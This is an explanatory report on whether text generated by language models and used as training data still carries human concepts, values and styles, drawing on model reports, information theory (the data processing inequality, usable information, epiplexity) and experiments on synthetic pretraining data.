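# Whether training data written by AI models still carries human concepts, values and styles

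## How language models come to be trained on text written by other models

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and developers measure training data in them. The program writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating the step. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on such models. At first, people wrote nearly all the training text, which included web pages, books, forum threads and computer code. Developers now add very large amounts of text written by other language models. A model trained on this text may still learn from people indirectly, depending on which human concepts, values and styles carry over into the text.

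### Pretraining, fine-tuning and distillation

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model runs through trillions of tokens, and at each position it predicts the next token from the ones before. An automatic procedure then nudges the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the token that did come next would get a higher probability another time. For a text of T tokens x₁, …, x_T, training pushes down the quantity

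loss = −(1/T) · Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

which is small when the model gave high probability to what was actually there. Nobody defines a promise for the model or explains how a recipe goes. It picks such things up because they help with prediction. What comes out is a base model, which can continue almost any document but does not reliably do what a user asks.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) is a report on a family of six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models, a laboratory in Abu Dhabi. It describes a document as a set of labels, in which each token is treated as the right answer for the text before it. A page containing the line 2+2=5 has one wrong label among thousands of good ones. The formula does not account for who wrote the text, so a token affects the weights in the same way whether a person typed it or a model produced it.

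Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective set of examples, typically requests paired with good responses. Reinforcement learning often follows. The model attempts tasks, a test or a judge scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how the chip maker NVIDIA pretrained a model on 25 trillion tokens and then fine-tuned it on more than 18 million examples, with many of the responses written by other companies' models. NVIDIA and the Abu Dhabi institute also put request-and-response text into pretraining, so the stages are less distinct than they were.

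In distillation, one model (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). In the simplest version, the teacher writes text and the student trains on it like any other text. In a version that imitates the teacher more closely, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible next tokens. For the smaller of the two models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA ran a trillion tokens through a larger model and recorded the probabilities of its 128 most likely tokens at each position. Matching those probabilities made up nine tenths of the student's loss, and predicting the real next token made up the rest. So a student can train on a sentence that a person wrote and still learn mostly what its teacher would have put next.

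### Human priors

A model trained on human writing reproduces many of the concepts, values and styles in that writing by default. The term "human priors" refers to these defaults.

Borrowing a bicycle and stealing it can look identical on camera, but they differ in permission and intent. People often draw this distinction in their writing. A model that uses "borrow" and "steal" properly has learned a human concept, in this case a way of sorting events.

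Norms such as the one that breaking a promise to a friend needs an excuse already enter generated text fairly directly. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA built multiple-choice questions about moral situations from two existing datasets of stories, norms and actions, then had one of Alibaba's Qwen models write out the reasoning. The norms therefore came from the datasets rather than from the model. Generated text can also carry values that not everyone shares. While auditing its fine-tuning data for *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA found that some teacher models occasionally produced responses that promoted nationalistic narratives. It deleted examples containing phrases like "our nation/party", which presumably reflected some people's views at some point.

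For style there is a nice accidental case in *K2-Horizon*. The institute had GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, write programming exercises by the million, and 73% of them ended with "Good luck!", often with a rocket emoji. Human teachers write that too. They surely do not write it on three exercises out of four. The phrase fits the definition of a human prior, while its frequency looks like the model's own contribution. (The institute stripped the sign-off before training.)

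### Kinds of generated data

Generated data is training text written by a model, which is called the generator. Developers use the term for very different kinds of text. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model from the Russian company Yandex, divides the training corpus into natural, semi-synthetic and fully synthetic data. Semi-synthetic data covers augmented web pages and solutions that a model generated or corrected for existing problems. In fully synthetic data, both the tasks and the solutions are new. A finer scale than these three categories helps, because the human contribution decreases gradually.

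Rewriting stays closest to a human source. The generator rephrases an existing document, called the seed text. *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (Tramel, 2026), a set of lecture slides by an NVIDIA researcher, gives the example of a sentence about California generating about 285 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2019, nearly a fifth of it from solar. The rewritten sentence keeps the state, year, amount and solar share but changes nearly everything else. Translating a document or converting a Python program into C++ works the same way.

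*Kimi K2* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company Moonshot, explains why a developer might train a model on text that another model has rewritten. One pass over a factual text is too little for a model to absorb it, while repeated passes over the same wording bring diminishing returns and a growing risk that the model fits the wording too closely. Moonshot compared three ways of training on encyclopedia text and tested each with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model answered 23.76% correctly after ten passes over the original, 27.39% after ten passes over a single rewrite, and 28.94% after one pass over ten different rewrites. Moonshot also checked that each rewritten passage agreed in meaning with its source, but a passage could pass this check and still lose the author's irony or hesitation.

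One step further from human text, a model composes a text from a topic. A prompt might ask for a textbook chapter on binary search, with exercises for beginners, without supplying a source document. Microsoft tried this early. As Tramel recounts, its 2023 Phi-1 model had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about seven billion tokens of synthetic textbooks. A model that gets the same request repeatedly tends to write the same thing. For the exercises in *K2-Horizon*, the institute therefore drew at random from 1,304 programs that implement standard algorithms and data structures, added a snippet of real code for inspiration, and varied settings such as difficulty and field of application. The algorithms and settings alone allow some 66 billion combinations. People wrote the programs and most of the snippets, but the resulting exercises can't be attributed to any particular person.

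Question-and-answer data varies in how closely it follows a source text. NVIDIA's fact-seeking set for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* follows one closely. A Qwen model received a statement from a Wikipedia article and wrote a question that the statement answers. Given the California sentence, it might ask what share of the state's electricity came from solar power in 2019. The chat data in *Nemotron 3 Nano* is less tied to a source. Models answered requests from public collections of chatbot conversations without a document to consult, so they relied on what they had learned in training.

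Reasoning traces are the working that a model writes down before its answer. NVIDIA made one batch by giving a model a scientific passage, for example on the Diels–Alder reaction in chemistry, and having it write a hard question inspired by the passage. The model then answered the question in a separate run without the passage, so its working had to draw on what it had already learned. Humans contributed even less to the traces in *K2-Horizon*. The institute collected about 250 million mathematics problems, over 80% of them generated by simple programs (such as whether a large number is prime), and had Qwen and GPT-OSS solve them at length. In most of these documents, no human wrote the problem or the solution. The institute did not check the solutions against reference answers, reasoning that a trace with a wrong result still contains thousands of tokens of sound working.

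In the most extreme case, a model continues its own text. In some conversations in the same NVIDIA chat data, a real user wrote only the opening message. A model answered it, then wrote the user's next message and replied to that too.

This scale measures how directly a text derives from a human document, which is not quite the same as how closely it resembles human writing. A base model that writes a forum post from scratch imitates forum posts, while a chat model that rewrites a real post may flatten it into a chat model's tone. The text being rewritten can also be generated itself, even though rewrites are nominally the kind of data closest to a human source. The institute judged the reasoning traces in *K2-Horizon* monotonous in style and often unnatural, so it had GPT-OSS turn Qwen's traces into study guides and into dialogues such as debates and interviews. The dialogues alone came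 to 1.5 trillion tokens.

### The scale of current use

The largest figure comes from the same report, *K2-Horizon*, in which four of the six models trained on a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of them synthetic. Problem-solving with explicit reasoning makes up nearly 17% of the corpus. Even the part labeled "web" contains generated text from another developer, because it draws on collections that NVIDIA released publicly. About three quarters of the tokens the institute kept from those collections are rewrites, translations or question-and-answer pairs.

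NVIDIA has produced text on a similar scale. For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, it used a Qwen model and five prompts to rewrite web pages of good but not top quality from 110 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. This produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA translated English documents into 22 Indian languages, producing 2.83 trillion tokens. The relevant training stage set aside only 10 billion tokens for Indian-language text, natural and generated together, and NVIDIA offers the rest of the translated text to others. The amount of text a developer produces can be hundreds of times the amount it trains on, so it matters which figure the developer is quoting.

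PleIAs, a French company, has used the highest proportion of generated text, though on a much smaller scale. Its corpus SYNTH consists entirely of generated text, almost 80 billion tokens of it, and *It's All Training* (2026) reports on models trained only on this corpus, with no separate fine-tuning. The seeds are 58,698 Wikipedia articles, mostly from a list that Wikipedia's volunteers maintain of topics every encyclopedia should cover. They total about 80 million tokens, so the corpus has roughly a thousand generated tokens for each seed token. PleIAs had a leading large model write examples, then fine-tuned smaller models on them to generate the corpus. The reasoning traces use a shorthand with arrows for inference and filled or empty circles for how certain a step is.

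The two largest models trained on only a small fraction as many tokens as Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, but came within five points of its average score on 22 multiple-choice tests. They did much worse on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web, as one would expect from such a narrow set of seeds.

These developers all publish their recipes, but the companies behind the best-known commercial models mostly do not. According to *It's All Training*, many leading laboratories have built generated datasets, none of which is public. The figures above therefore show that models are trained on generated text on a large scale, but not how much of it OpenAI, Anthropic or Google uses.

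### The claim and its stakes

This report examines the claim that model-generated text is still indirectly human data. The argument is that a model learns its concepts, values and styles from human writing and reproduces them in its output, so another model trained on that output learns them too. A stricter version of the claim relies on information theory. One objection to the claim is that prompts, filters and rewards dilute the human share.

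In practice, a model trained on synthetic text can be more than one remove from human writers. A SYNTH model's training data traces back through smaller models to the large model they learned from, and then to Wikipedia's volunteers.

The question matters because some common expectations of AI models rest partly on the models having learned from human writing. People expect a model asked to clear up an overfull inbox to understand, as a colleague would, that they don't want everything deleted. They also expect it to recognise a swindle without being given a definition, and to make mistakes that a person can follow. If training data stops being human in the relevant sense, these expectations are less justified and need other support, such as direct tests of behaviour. They could still be correct, since a model might learn decent values from text that no person wrote. Human writing was never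 a guarantee of good conduct either, because it includes a fair amount of fraud and cruelty.

Developers also move away from human text on purpose, not only because they are running short of it. *SYNTH* (2025), the announcement of the PleIAs corpus, points out that reasoning models need records of thoughts and actions that people generally do not write down. *Kimi K2* opens with the hope that models that learn from their own experience will overcome the limits of "static human-generated data". The Abu Dhabi institute says in *K2-Horizon* that it aims to extend what its models can produce beyond natural data, partly by adding content that is scarce or absent there. Where such efforts succeed, a student model learns from passages with no human original, and anything human in them has to come through the weights of the model that wrote them.

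## The compression argument and what information theory proves

The strict version of the claim is that a generator can only write down what it learned from people, so its output is human writing in another form, perhaps slightly degraded. This argument relies on a theorem from information theory about copies of copies. The theorem does apply to generated data, but it proves something narrower than the claim and doesn't account for how much computation is needed.

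### Language models as compressors

A compressor saves space by giving short codes to likely things and long codes to unlikely ones. The ideal code length for a token with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits. A token to which the model gave even odds costs one bit, and a token to which it gave one chance in 1,024 costs ten. Summed over a text, these lengths come to

−Σ log₂ p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

which is the pretraining loss again, added up instead of averaged and measured in bits. Learning to predict text and learning to compress it are the same task.

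Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, used language models to compress files. They used arithmetic coding, which starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next symbols in proportion to their probabilities. If the text begins with the letters A and I, and the model gives A a probability of 0.45, the encoder keeps the interval from 0 to 0.45. It then divides that interval among the possible second letters and keeps the part for I, from 0.09 to 0.36. The final interval's width equals the probability the model gave the whole text. Any number inside that interval can serve as the code, and a narrower interval needs a number with more digits. A receiver with the same model can repeat the divisions to recover every character.

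Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters (weights), shrank the first billion bytes of English Wikipedia to 8.3% of their size this way. The ordinary compression program gzip shrank them to 32.3%. This comparison favors Chinchilla because it leaves out the model itself, which the receiver also needs and which takes up 140 gigabytes. With the model included, the compressed file is about 140 times as large as the original. Once its own size is counted, such a model compresses effectively only on terabytes of text, roughly the amount developers train it on.

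The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang popularised the comparison with compression in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023). His essay opens with a 2013 incident at a German construction company, where workers photocopied a floor plan with rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres. On the copy, all three rooms were labelled 14.13, because the photocopier had classed the labels as similar enough to store only one of them. Chiang was worried that the copy still looked sharp. He saw a chatbot's fabrications as the same kind of error, since a program that keeps one per cent of the web has to fill in the rest, and does so with fluent sentences.

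Chiang's essay also contains the best reason to think that "blurry" understates what compression can do. The way to shrink a file of a million worked sums the most would be to derive the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator, which could then produce correct sums that were never in the file. Chiang doubted that language models did this, since GPT-3 got only about a tenth of five-digit sums right and seemed not to carry the one. That judgement was about a model from 2020, and it doesn't change the general point that a compressor that finds a rule can write things its source never contained. Delétang and his coauthors found a hint of this too. Chinchilla, trained mainly on text, compressed photographs better than the image format PNG and recorded speech better than the audio format FLAC, so some of what it had learned from human writing was not specific to writing.

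A model can store only a limited amount of information. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this limit by training models on random data, which contain no patterns to generalise from. GPT-style models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. The largest model in the study had 1.5 billion parameters. If the rate holds for larger models, one with eight billion parameters can store about 3.6 gigabytes, including facts, grammar, human values and the model's own quirks. Such a model may write trillions of tokens, but anything they contain about people must have come from the prompt or been stored in those 3.6 gigabytes.

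### Sampling as a second copy

Arithmetic coding also works in reverse. Decoding a random number between 0 and 1 with the model produces the kind of text to which the model assigns high probability, and ordinary sampling is equivalent to this. A document that a generator writes from memory therefore comes only from its weights and a stream of random choices. The weights are already a compressed copy of the generator's training data, and a student model trained on many such documents makes a compressed copy of that copy.

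A good compressor does not necessarily write well, as Delétang and colleagues point out. They gave Chinchilla the left half of each row of pixels in a photograph and let it continue the row. The continuations looked plausible at first but got worse further along, because the model was building on each small error it had already made.

Chiang expected repeated copying to degrade text, as repeatedly saving a JPEG degrades an image. He predicted that OpenAI would make every effort to keep model-written text out of the training data for GPT-4. As a test of quality, he suggested that a company's willingness to train a new model on an old model's output should raise confidence in that output, and that the analogy would no longer apply once models wrote text as good as the text they had learned from. Developers now train on trillions of tokens of model output, which counts against his analogy by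 that test, although they do much more than copy the text. But the test concerns quality. A generated textbook chapter might be excellent training material and still have lost much of what its human sources contained, so finding out how much is left requires a measure of that content.

### The data processing inequality

Information theory has such a measure. The entropy of something is the uncertainty about it in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information between A and B, written I(A;B), is the number of bits of uncertainty about A that disappear when one learns B. Let H be the human source, G the generator and S the text it generates. When the generator writes from memory, the text depends on people only by way of the generator, so the three form a chain, H → G → S. The data processing inequality then states that

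I(H;S) ≤ I(H;G).

No way of turning the weights into text, random or otherwise, gives a text that contains more about the human source than the weights do. The proof is short. There are two ways to split up what the generator and its text together reveal about the source:

I(H;G) + I(H;S|G) = I(H;S) + I(H;G|S).

The vertical bar means "given". Someone who has the generator can learn nothing further about people from its text, so the term I(H;S|G) is zero. The term I(H;G|S) cannot be negative, so the inequality follows. I(H;G|S) is also the exact size of the loss, which is how much someone could still learn about people from the weights after reading everything in S.

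Generating more data does not raise the limit. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) gives a version of the inequality for simulated physical measurements, whose bound is the same for ten generated samples as for ten million. It compares the extra samples to an enlarged photograph, which has more pixels but no more resolution.

As a toy example, suppose a person answers a yes-or-no question and either answer is equally likely, so the answer carries one bit. The generator has a 10% chance of learning the answer wrong, and another 10% chance of making an error when it writes the answer down.

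| | Chance of matching the person's answer | Information about the person's answer | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's answer | 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| What the generator learned | 90% | 0.53 bits | 1 bit |
| What the generator wrote | 82% | 0.32 bits | 1 bit |

The written answer is right if both steps went well or if the two errors cancelled out, which gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. For an error rate e, the information left is

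1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

An error rate of 10% destroys nearly half the information because nobody marks the wrong answers. Correcting a long list of answers would require identifying which tenth is wrong, and that takes 0.47 bits for each answer in the list.

The last column is the important one for the claim. The written answers are still half yes and half no, so a file of them has as much entropy as a file of the originals. Nothing about the file's size or variety reveals that only 0.32 bits per answer still concern the people who were asked. The other 0.68 bits can be accounted for exactly:

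1 = 0.32 + 0.21 + 0.47.

The 0.47 bits are noise added in the writing step. The 0.21 bits come from mistakes that the generator made while learning and then wrote down. A student could learn these mistakes, and they are information about the generator, but they don't correspond to anything a person said.

The inequality therefore sets a maximum for how much of the text is about humans. It does not show that the rest is also human, which the strict version of the claim requires. The generator learned about people only from their writing, but its text can still be full of things that are not knowledge about people.

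Mutual information is also an awkward measure of values. Suppose a generator has correctly learned a person's yes-or-no answers but always writes the opposite. Its output keeps the full bit, because a reader who knew about the reversal could recover every answer, but it never agrees with the person. Suppose instead that nine people in ten answer yes and a generator always writes yes. It agrees with nine people in ten, but its output contains no information about any of them. The second case matters more here because a norm that practically everyone shares, such as not torturing children for fun, leaves hardly any uncertainty to remove and so contributes hardly any bits. Such a norm is also among the things a generator is most likely to copy correctly, because it appears throughout the training data. A generator's output can therefore have low mutual information with human writing and still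 express values that most people would recognise as their own.

The error rates in the example are invented. The rates for real text have to be measured in experiments, and they are surely much lower for things people write constantly than for things they write only once.

### What the rest consists of

Some of the remainder is sampling noise. Whether the cyclist in a generated arithmetic problem is named Anna or Tomás may depend only on a random draw. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) proves that such internal randomness cannot add information about the source. It only gives a developer more varied outputs to choose from.

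The generator's inductive bias also contributes, as in GPT-OSS's habit of signing off with "Good luck!". In another case, Li and colleagues were training a model to infer from a conversation what the user wanted from a reply, then judge whether the reply complied. Each new version trained on the previous version's decisions, with no outside standard to correct it. The acceptance rate fell every time until the judge rejected nearly everything, even though the replies it was judging stayed the same. No person had supplied this strictness, and unlike random noise, it moved in one direction.

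A generator's inductive bias can be useful. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* concludes that if generated samples help at all in its setting, this bias must be the reason, because the samples contain no new information. The generator smooths out accidents of the particular sample, as a curve fitted through scattered measurements does. A model might learn more easily from such a copy than from the original data, although the copy contains less information.

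The last ingredient is outside input, and here the chain H → G → S no longer describes what happens. If a developer hands the generator a Wikipedia article to rewrite, human content reaches the text by a second route. With E for the outside input, the limit becomes

I(H;S) ≤ I(H;G) + I(H;E|G),

where the added term is whatever the input reveals about people that the generator did not already contain. Li and colleagues derive this formula for a different purpose. In their version, the source is the structure of a task, such as what makes a proof valid, and typical outside inputs are proof checkers and software tests. A seed text can bring in a great deal about people. A compiler's verdict on a program mainly brings in whether the program compiles. Both count as new information, and only the seed text makes the data more human. (People who select among outputs add bits of their own.)

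Li and colleagues call a training loop without outside signals "closed" and describe model collapse as its predicted outcome. This goes slightly further than the inequality, which on its own rules out an increase in information but allows it to stay the same. The decline comes from limited samples and imperfect training, as they also acknowledge.

Much confusion in this area comes from the word "information". *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Synthetic Data in LLM Post-Training* (Gan and Liu, 2025) defines the "information gain" of generated data as the entropy of the generator's output minus the mutual information between the prompt and the output. This measures what the generator adds to the prompt, as intended, but a generator that answered every prompt with random letters would also have a very large information gain. The measure combines the human knowledge stored in the weights,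 the model's own tendencies and the randomness of sampling into one number. In the paper's simulation, the generator even includes some randomly placed clusters of data alongside those that belong to the task. A developer could therefore truthfully report that a generator added information to its prompts, but nobody could tell from this whether that information came from people.

### The cost of computing

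The most serious objection to using the inequality in this debate is that it does not account for the work of drawing conclusions. In Shannon's theory, the rules of chess and a description of a search procedure already contain the best move in every position, but someone who has just read the rules will still struggle to find it.

In *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2025) argues that the inequality "means much less than meets the eye", because nobody can run the ideal procedure that would extract everything from a dataset. How much a learner extracts depends on how much computing someone does. Suppose a developer has Stockfish, a leading chess program, play a large number of games and trains a language model on the transcripts. In principle, a short search program could work out everything in them from the rules, given enough time. Yet the language model learns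 to play fairly good fast chess without searching. Gwern concludes that the transcripts pass on computation that Stockfish has already done, so the model does not have to repeat it.

DeepMind had already run a similar experiment. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took ten million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. At a twentieth of a second per move, this produced about 15 billion estimates and took 8,864 days of single-processor computing. They then trained a model with 270 million parameters to predict the estimates directly. To play, the model rates each legal move and picks the best, without looking ahead. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It could not have done this by memorising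 positions, since practically every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. Against other programs it did worse, with a rating of 2299 to Stockfish's 2713, so it had not learned everything that Stockfish gains by searching ahead.

The student's positions came from games that people played, so human habits determined which situations it learned about. Stockfish's evaluation also derives partly from human knowledge, because its developers trained it on estimates from an earlier version that relied on human rules of thumb. But Stockfish's estimates come from searching through continuations, most of which nobody has ever played. AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier game-playing program, used neither human games nor rules of thumb, and learned by playing against itself from the rules alone. People invented the rules of chess, but those rules fit on a page and contain far less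 than AlphaZero's knowledge of openings and tactics.

Gwern's argument refutes the claim that training on model output must be pointless, but it is weak support for the view that generated data is still human, because no person wrote what the computation adds. The inequality also still holds, since 15 billion Stockfish estimates can be far better than human chess without containing any more information about how humans play.

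Another of Gwern's arguments gives the view more support. The inequality compares a text with the generator that wrote it, but a student model may have much less information than that generator. Developers have different private datasets, and some datasets no longer exist. According to Gwern, OpenAI has deleted the ones it used for the original GPT-3, so GPT-3's output may preserve something from books that a later model was never trained on. Developers also can't go back and hire human raters from 2020, but they may still be able to use a model that learned from them. A student that learns from such a model acquires human information that is new to it, which the inequality does not rule out.

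### Usable information

Two groups have tried to build the cost of computing into the definition of information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a limited reader. They describe the reader by a set V of prediction methods that it is able to use. The usable information that X provides about Y is the drop in the reader's best achievable code length for Y once it can consult X:

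I_V(X → Y) = L_V(Y) − L_V(Y|X).

L_V is the shortest average code length that any method in V achieves. If V contains every possible method, the formula gives Shannon's mutual information and the inequality holds again.

The data processing inequality can fail when information is measured by what a reader with limited computing power can use. Xu and colleagues give the example of someone who intercepts an opponent's encrypted messages. If the public key is known, the encrypted text contains as much Shannon information about the opponent's plans as the plain text, because unlimited computing would break the code. An actual reader can learn almost nothing from the text until it is decrypted, so decryption raises the usable information from about zero to a great deal. Xu and colleagues describe this as information created by computation, in violation of the inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024),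 which applies the same measure to datasets, rejects the word "violation", arguing that processing makes existing information more usable and creates none. The two accounts don't really conflict, because the inequality applies to Shannon information, and usable information is a different quantity that can increase.

This form of the computation objection supports the compression argument. By the data processing inequality, a generator's weights contain at least as much information about people as anything it writes from memory. But a student model that learns from text can't use a list of eight billion numbers. Sampling turns some of that content into sentences the student can learn from. *Kimi K2* reports a similar effect with rewritten encyclopedia text, which taught a model more than repeating the original did. In both cases, the content is still human after the processing.

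Whether more usable information about Y means better access to something human depends on Y, which the definition lets the analyst choose. That access improves if Y is an opponent's plans or what an encyclopedia's authors knew. If Y is which side will win from a chess position, Stockfish's estimates also raise the usable information, but that information has little to do with people.

### Epiplexity

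Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, wanted a measure that does without a Y. Developers who train a general model don't know all the tasks it will face, and they would like to know how much there is to learn from a dataset as such. The proposed answer, epiplexity, goes back to the idea of describing data in two parts: first a program that captures the regularities, then whatever the program fails to predict. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T, find the one that minimises

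|P| + average of log₂(1/P(X)),

where |P| is the program's length in bits and P(X) the probability it gives to the data. The length of the winning program is the epiplexity of the data, the amount of structure that a learner with that much time can extract. The other term is the time-bounded entropy, or what still looks random to such a learner.

Random digits have high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts them better than a trivial one. A string of alternating zeros and ones has little of either. Pseudorandom numbers show the effect of the time limit. A formula expands a short seed into a long string, which has no more Shannon entropy than the seed, but a learner with limited time can predict it no better than coin tosses. Language models normally sample with such formulas, so even the "noise" in generated text is strictly speaking computed.

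Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to test whether computing can create structure as well as apparent noise. A cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The researchers ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. With rule 15, the models soon predicted everything and had little to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress because they could not distinguish the result from random noise. With rule 54, they kept improving slowly throughout training, and the epiplexity was high. The three programs are about equally short and need the same amount of computing, but only rule 54 produced much learnable structure from its random starting rows, and it did so without any human text.

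Human data can also yield more structure without any change in what people contributed. Finzi and colleagues trained models on Lichess games in two formats. One listed the moves and then the final position, and the other listed the final position and then the moves. The second format is harder because the model has to work out which moves could have led to the position. It had higher epiplexity, and models trained on it were later more accurate at judging which side stood better. The paper also quotes the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who makes a similar point about murder mysteries. To predict the name the detective reveals at the end, a model must work out who did it. The author may have picked the murderer first, so predicting the name can take reasoning that the author never did.

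One of the paper's methods for measuring epiplexity applies directly to a student model trained on text sampled from a teacher model. At each training step, one counts how many more bits the student's code would need for the teacher's text than the teacher's own code would. The total is approximately the number of bits needed to describe the trained student. A student that already predicts exactly as its teacher does learns nothing from more of the teacher's text, and the more their predictions differ, the more it has to learn. The count includes every difference between the two models, from the teacher's knowledge of history to its frequent use of rocket emojis.

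The theory is new and parts of it are uncertain. Its proofs assume the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Cryptographers rely on these functions, but nobody has proved they exist. Even with that assumption, the proofs only guarantee that there is data whose epiplexity grows with the logarithm of its length, which is very slow growth. The larger amounts come from measurements on trained networks. These measurements give a plausible ranking, with web text above chess games and chess games above a collection of small synthetic images.

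Epiplexity's main limitation for the question of human content is that it measures the amount of structure "irrespective of its content", as Finzi and colleagues state. A thousand pages of letters and a thousand pages of output from the cellular automaton rule 54 could have equal epiplexity. A follow-up, *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026), makes use of this by training a generator to write whatever teaches another model the most. The generator's reward depends on how much a batch of its text lowers the learner's loss on the text generated so far, and does not include resemblance to human writing.

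Still, structure that comes from computing can match human concepts. In the Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton, a simple rule produces small shapes that crawl across the grid and collide in regular ways, though the rule doesn't define them. People noticed these shapes and named them gliders, because following a glider is much easier than updating every cell. Finzi and colleagues expect a model with limited computing power to pick out the same shapes for the same reason. If it did so after training only on simulated grids, it would share a concept with people without having learned it from them.

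## What one round of generation keeps and loses

Information theory gives an upper limit on how much of a human source can survive in generated text, but the amount that does survive has to be measured. This section covers measurements of a single round, in which a model generates text once and researchers examine that text or train one student model on it. Concepts survive fairly well, but style becomes narrower, and the values in the text resemble those of some people far more than those of others.

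### Concepts

The cleanest test uses a generator that has learned only from the documents it will imitate. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) pretrained a three-billion-parameter model on web text, then automatically searched the same collection for pairs of related documents. They trained the model to write the second document in each pair when given the first. Ordinary pretraining raises p(d), the probability of each document on its own, while this step raises p(d₂|d₁), the probability of one document given a related one. They then gave the model seed texts from the collection and had it write a companion for each. They used no teacher model and no written instructions.

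To do this well, a model has to work out what the two documents in a pair have in common. Yang and colleagues express this as

p(d₂|d₁) = ∫ p(d₂|c) p(c|d₁) dc,

where c is a concept that both documents share. In effect, the model infers the concept from the seed and then writes something else about it. From a family's story about children and doughnuts, for instance, it produced anecdotes about parents giving their kids treats. The formula is an interpretation. Nobody looked for c inside the model, and another language model named the shared concepts afterwards.

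The researchers then trained three models from scratch on 200 billion tokens each. The first was trained on the same ten billion tokens of web text 20 times over. The second was trained on that text 12.5 times over, plus 75 billion generated tokens. The third was trained on 200 billion tokens of real text without repeats. The first model averaged 47.66% on six question-answering tests. The second scored 2.32 points higher and the third 5.54 points higher, so adding generated text achieved 42% of the gain from adding real text. In a run five times as long, it achieved 48%, though the gain from real text was then under two points. Presumably the generated text put some of the web text's content in a form that was easier to learn.

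The generated documents also contained more mistakes. An automatic fact-checker found errors in 15.1% of those from the smaller run and 8.7% of those from the larger one, compared with 1.8% of real documents. In one seed text, someone on a food forum ranks San Diego's coffeehouses, puts Caffe Calabria first "by far" and complains that Café Lestat doesn't know how to make excellent espresso. A document generated from it calls Café Lestat the stand-out and its baristas amazing. The generated version kept the concept of a coffeehouse review, including reviewers' interest in baristas, but reversed the reviewer's opinion.

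Most developers instead give a ready-made generator a prompt and a source document. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) generated over a trillion tokens to measure how much each ingredient contributes. Their standard student model had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 21 billion tokens, half of them generated and half ordinary web text. They scored it on 12 tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning.

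The prompt affected scores most. Student models averaged 15.31 when the generator had turned web pages into mathematical word problems, and 14.83 when it had turned them into tables with a question attached. Rewriting the pages in the style of Wikipedia gave only 13.14, below the 13.77 from a good web collection with no generated text. These scores measure only how useful the text is for training, so a word problem made from a page about gardening might score well even if it keeps almost nothing the gardener wrote.

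A larger generator hardly helped. With the word-problem prompt, a generator with one billion parameters produced better training data than one with 27 billion (15.31 against 14.76), although one with 270 million was too small. The larger model surely knows much more about the world, and that knowledge should have raised the students' scores if it had reached them, so a rewrite's content seems to come mainly from the page and the prompt. Page quality also mattered, but much less when the other half of the training text was good. With that half held at high quality, tutorials made from poor web pages scored 12.99 and tutorials made from good ones scored 14.30.

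Students trained partly on tables gained 18.72 points on a reading comprehension test but fell behind on HellaSwag, which asks how an everyday scene is likely to continue, and on PIQA, which tests practical sense about physical objects. Training on generated text alone made the loss worse, and adding web text back repaired much of it. Niklaus and colleagues attribute the loss to the reduced variety of language in the generated half. Tables and lists of questions may also keep what a page states directly but drop what it mentions in passing. For example, people rarely explain that a hot pan needs a cloth. They mention the cloth while telling a story about dinner, and a summary of the recipe leaves it out. Much of the common sense that people expect of a model is probably in remarks like that.

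### Style

*Domain Regeneration* (Ju, Blix and Williams, 2025) measured style at the level of grammar. The researchers gave instruction-tuned models, which are fine-tuned to follow requests, the openings of millions of Wikipedia articles and hundreds of thousands of news stories and had them write the rest. For ELI5, a forum where people ask for simple explanations, the models saw only the thread title. The researchers compared the results with the human originals on reading difficulty and four measures of sentence structure, such as how deeply phrases nest.

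The generated text varied less than the human text on nearly every measure. The one clear exception was nesting depth on ELI5, which varied about as much as in the originals. The average usually shifted too, and in most cases the long tail of unusually complicated sentences shrank. Comparing only average sentence length would miss these changes, since one Llama model's Wikipedia sentences averaged 23.2 words, close to the human average of 24.9. Reading difficulty rose for Wikipedia and fell for ELI5, so the models exaggerated the difference between an encyclopedia and a simple explanation.

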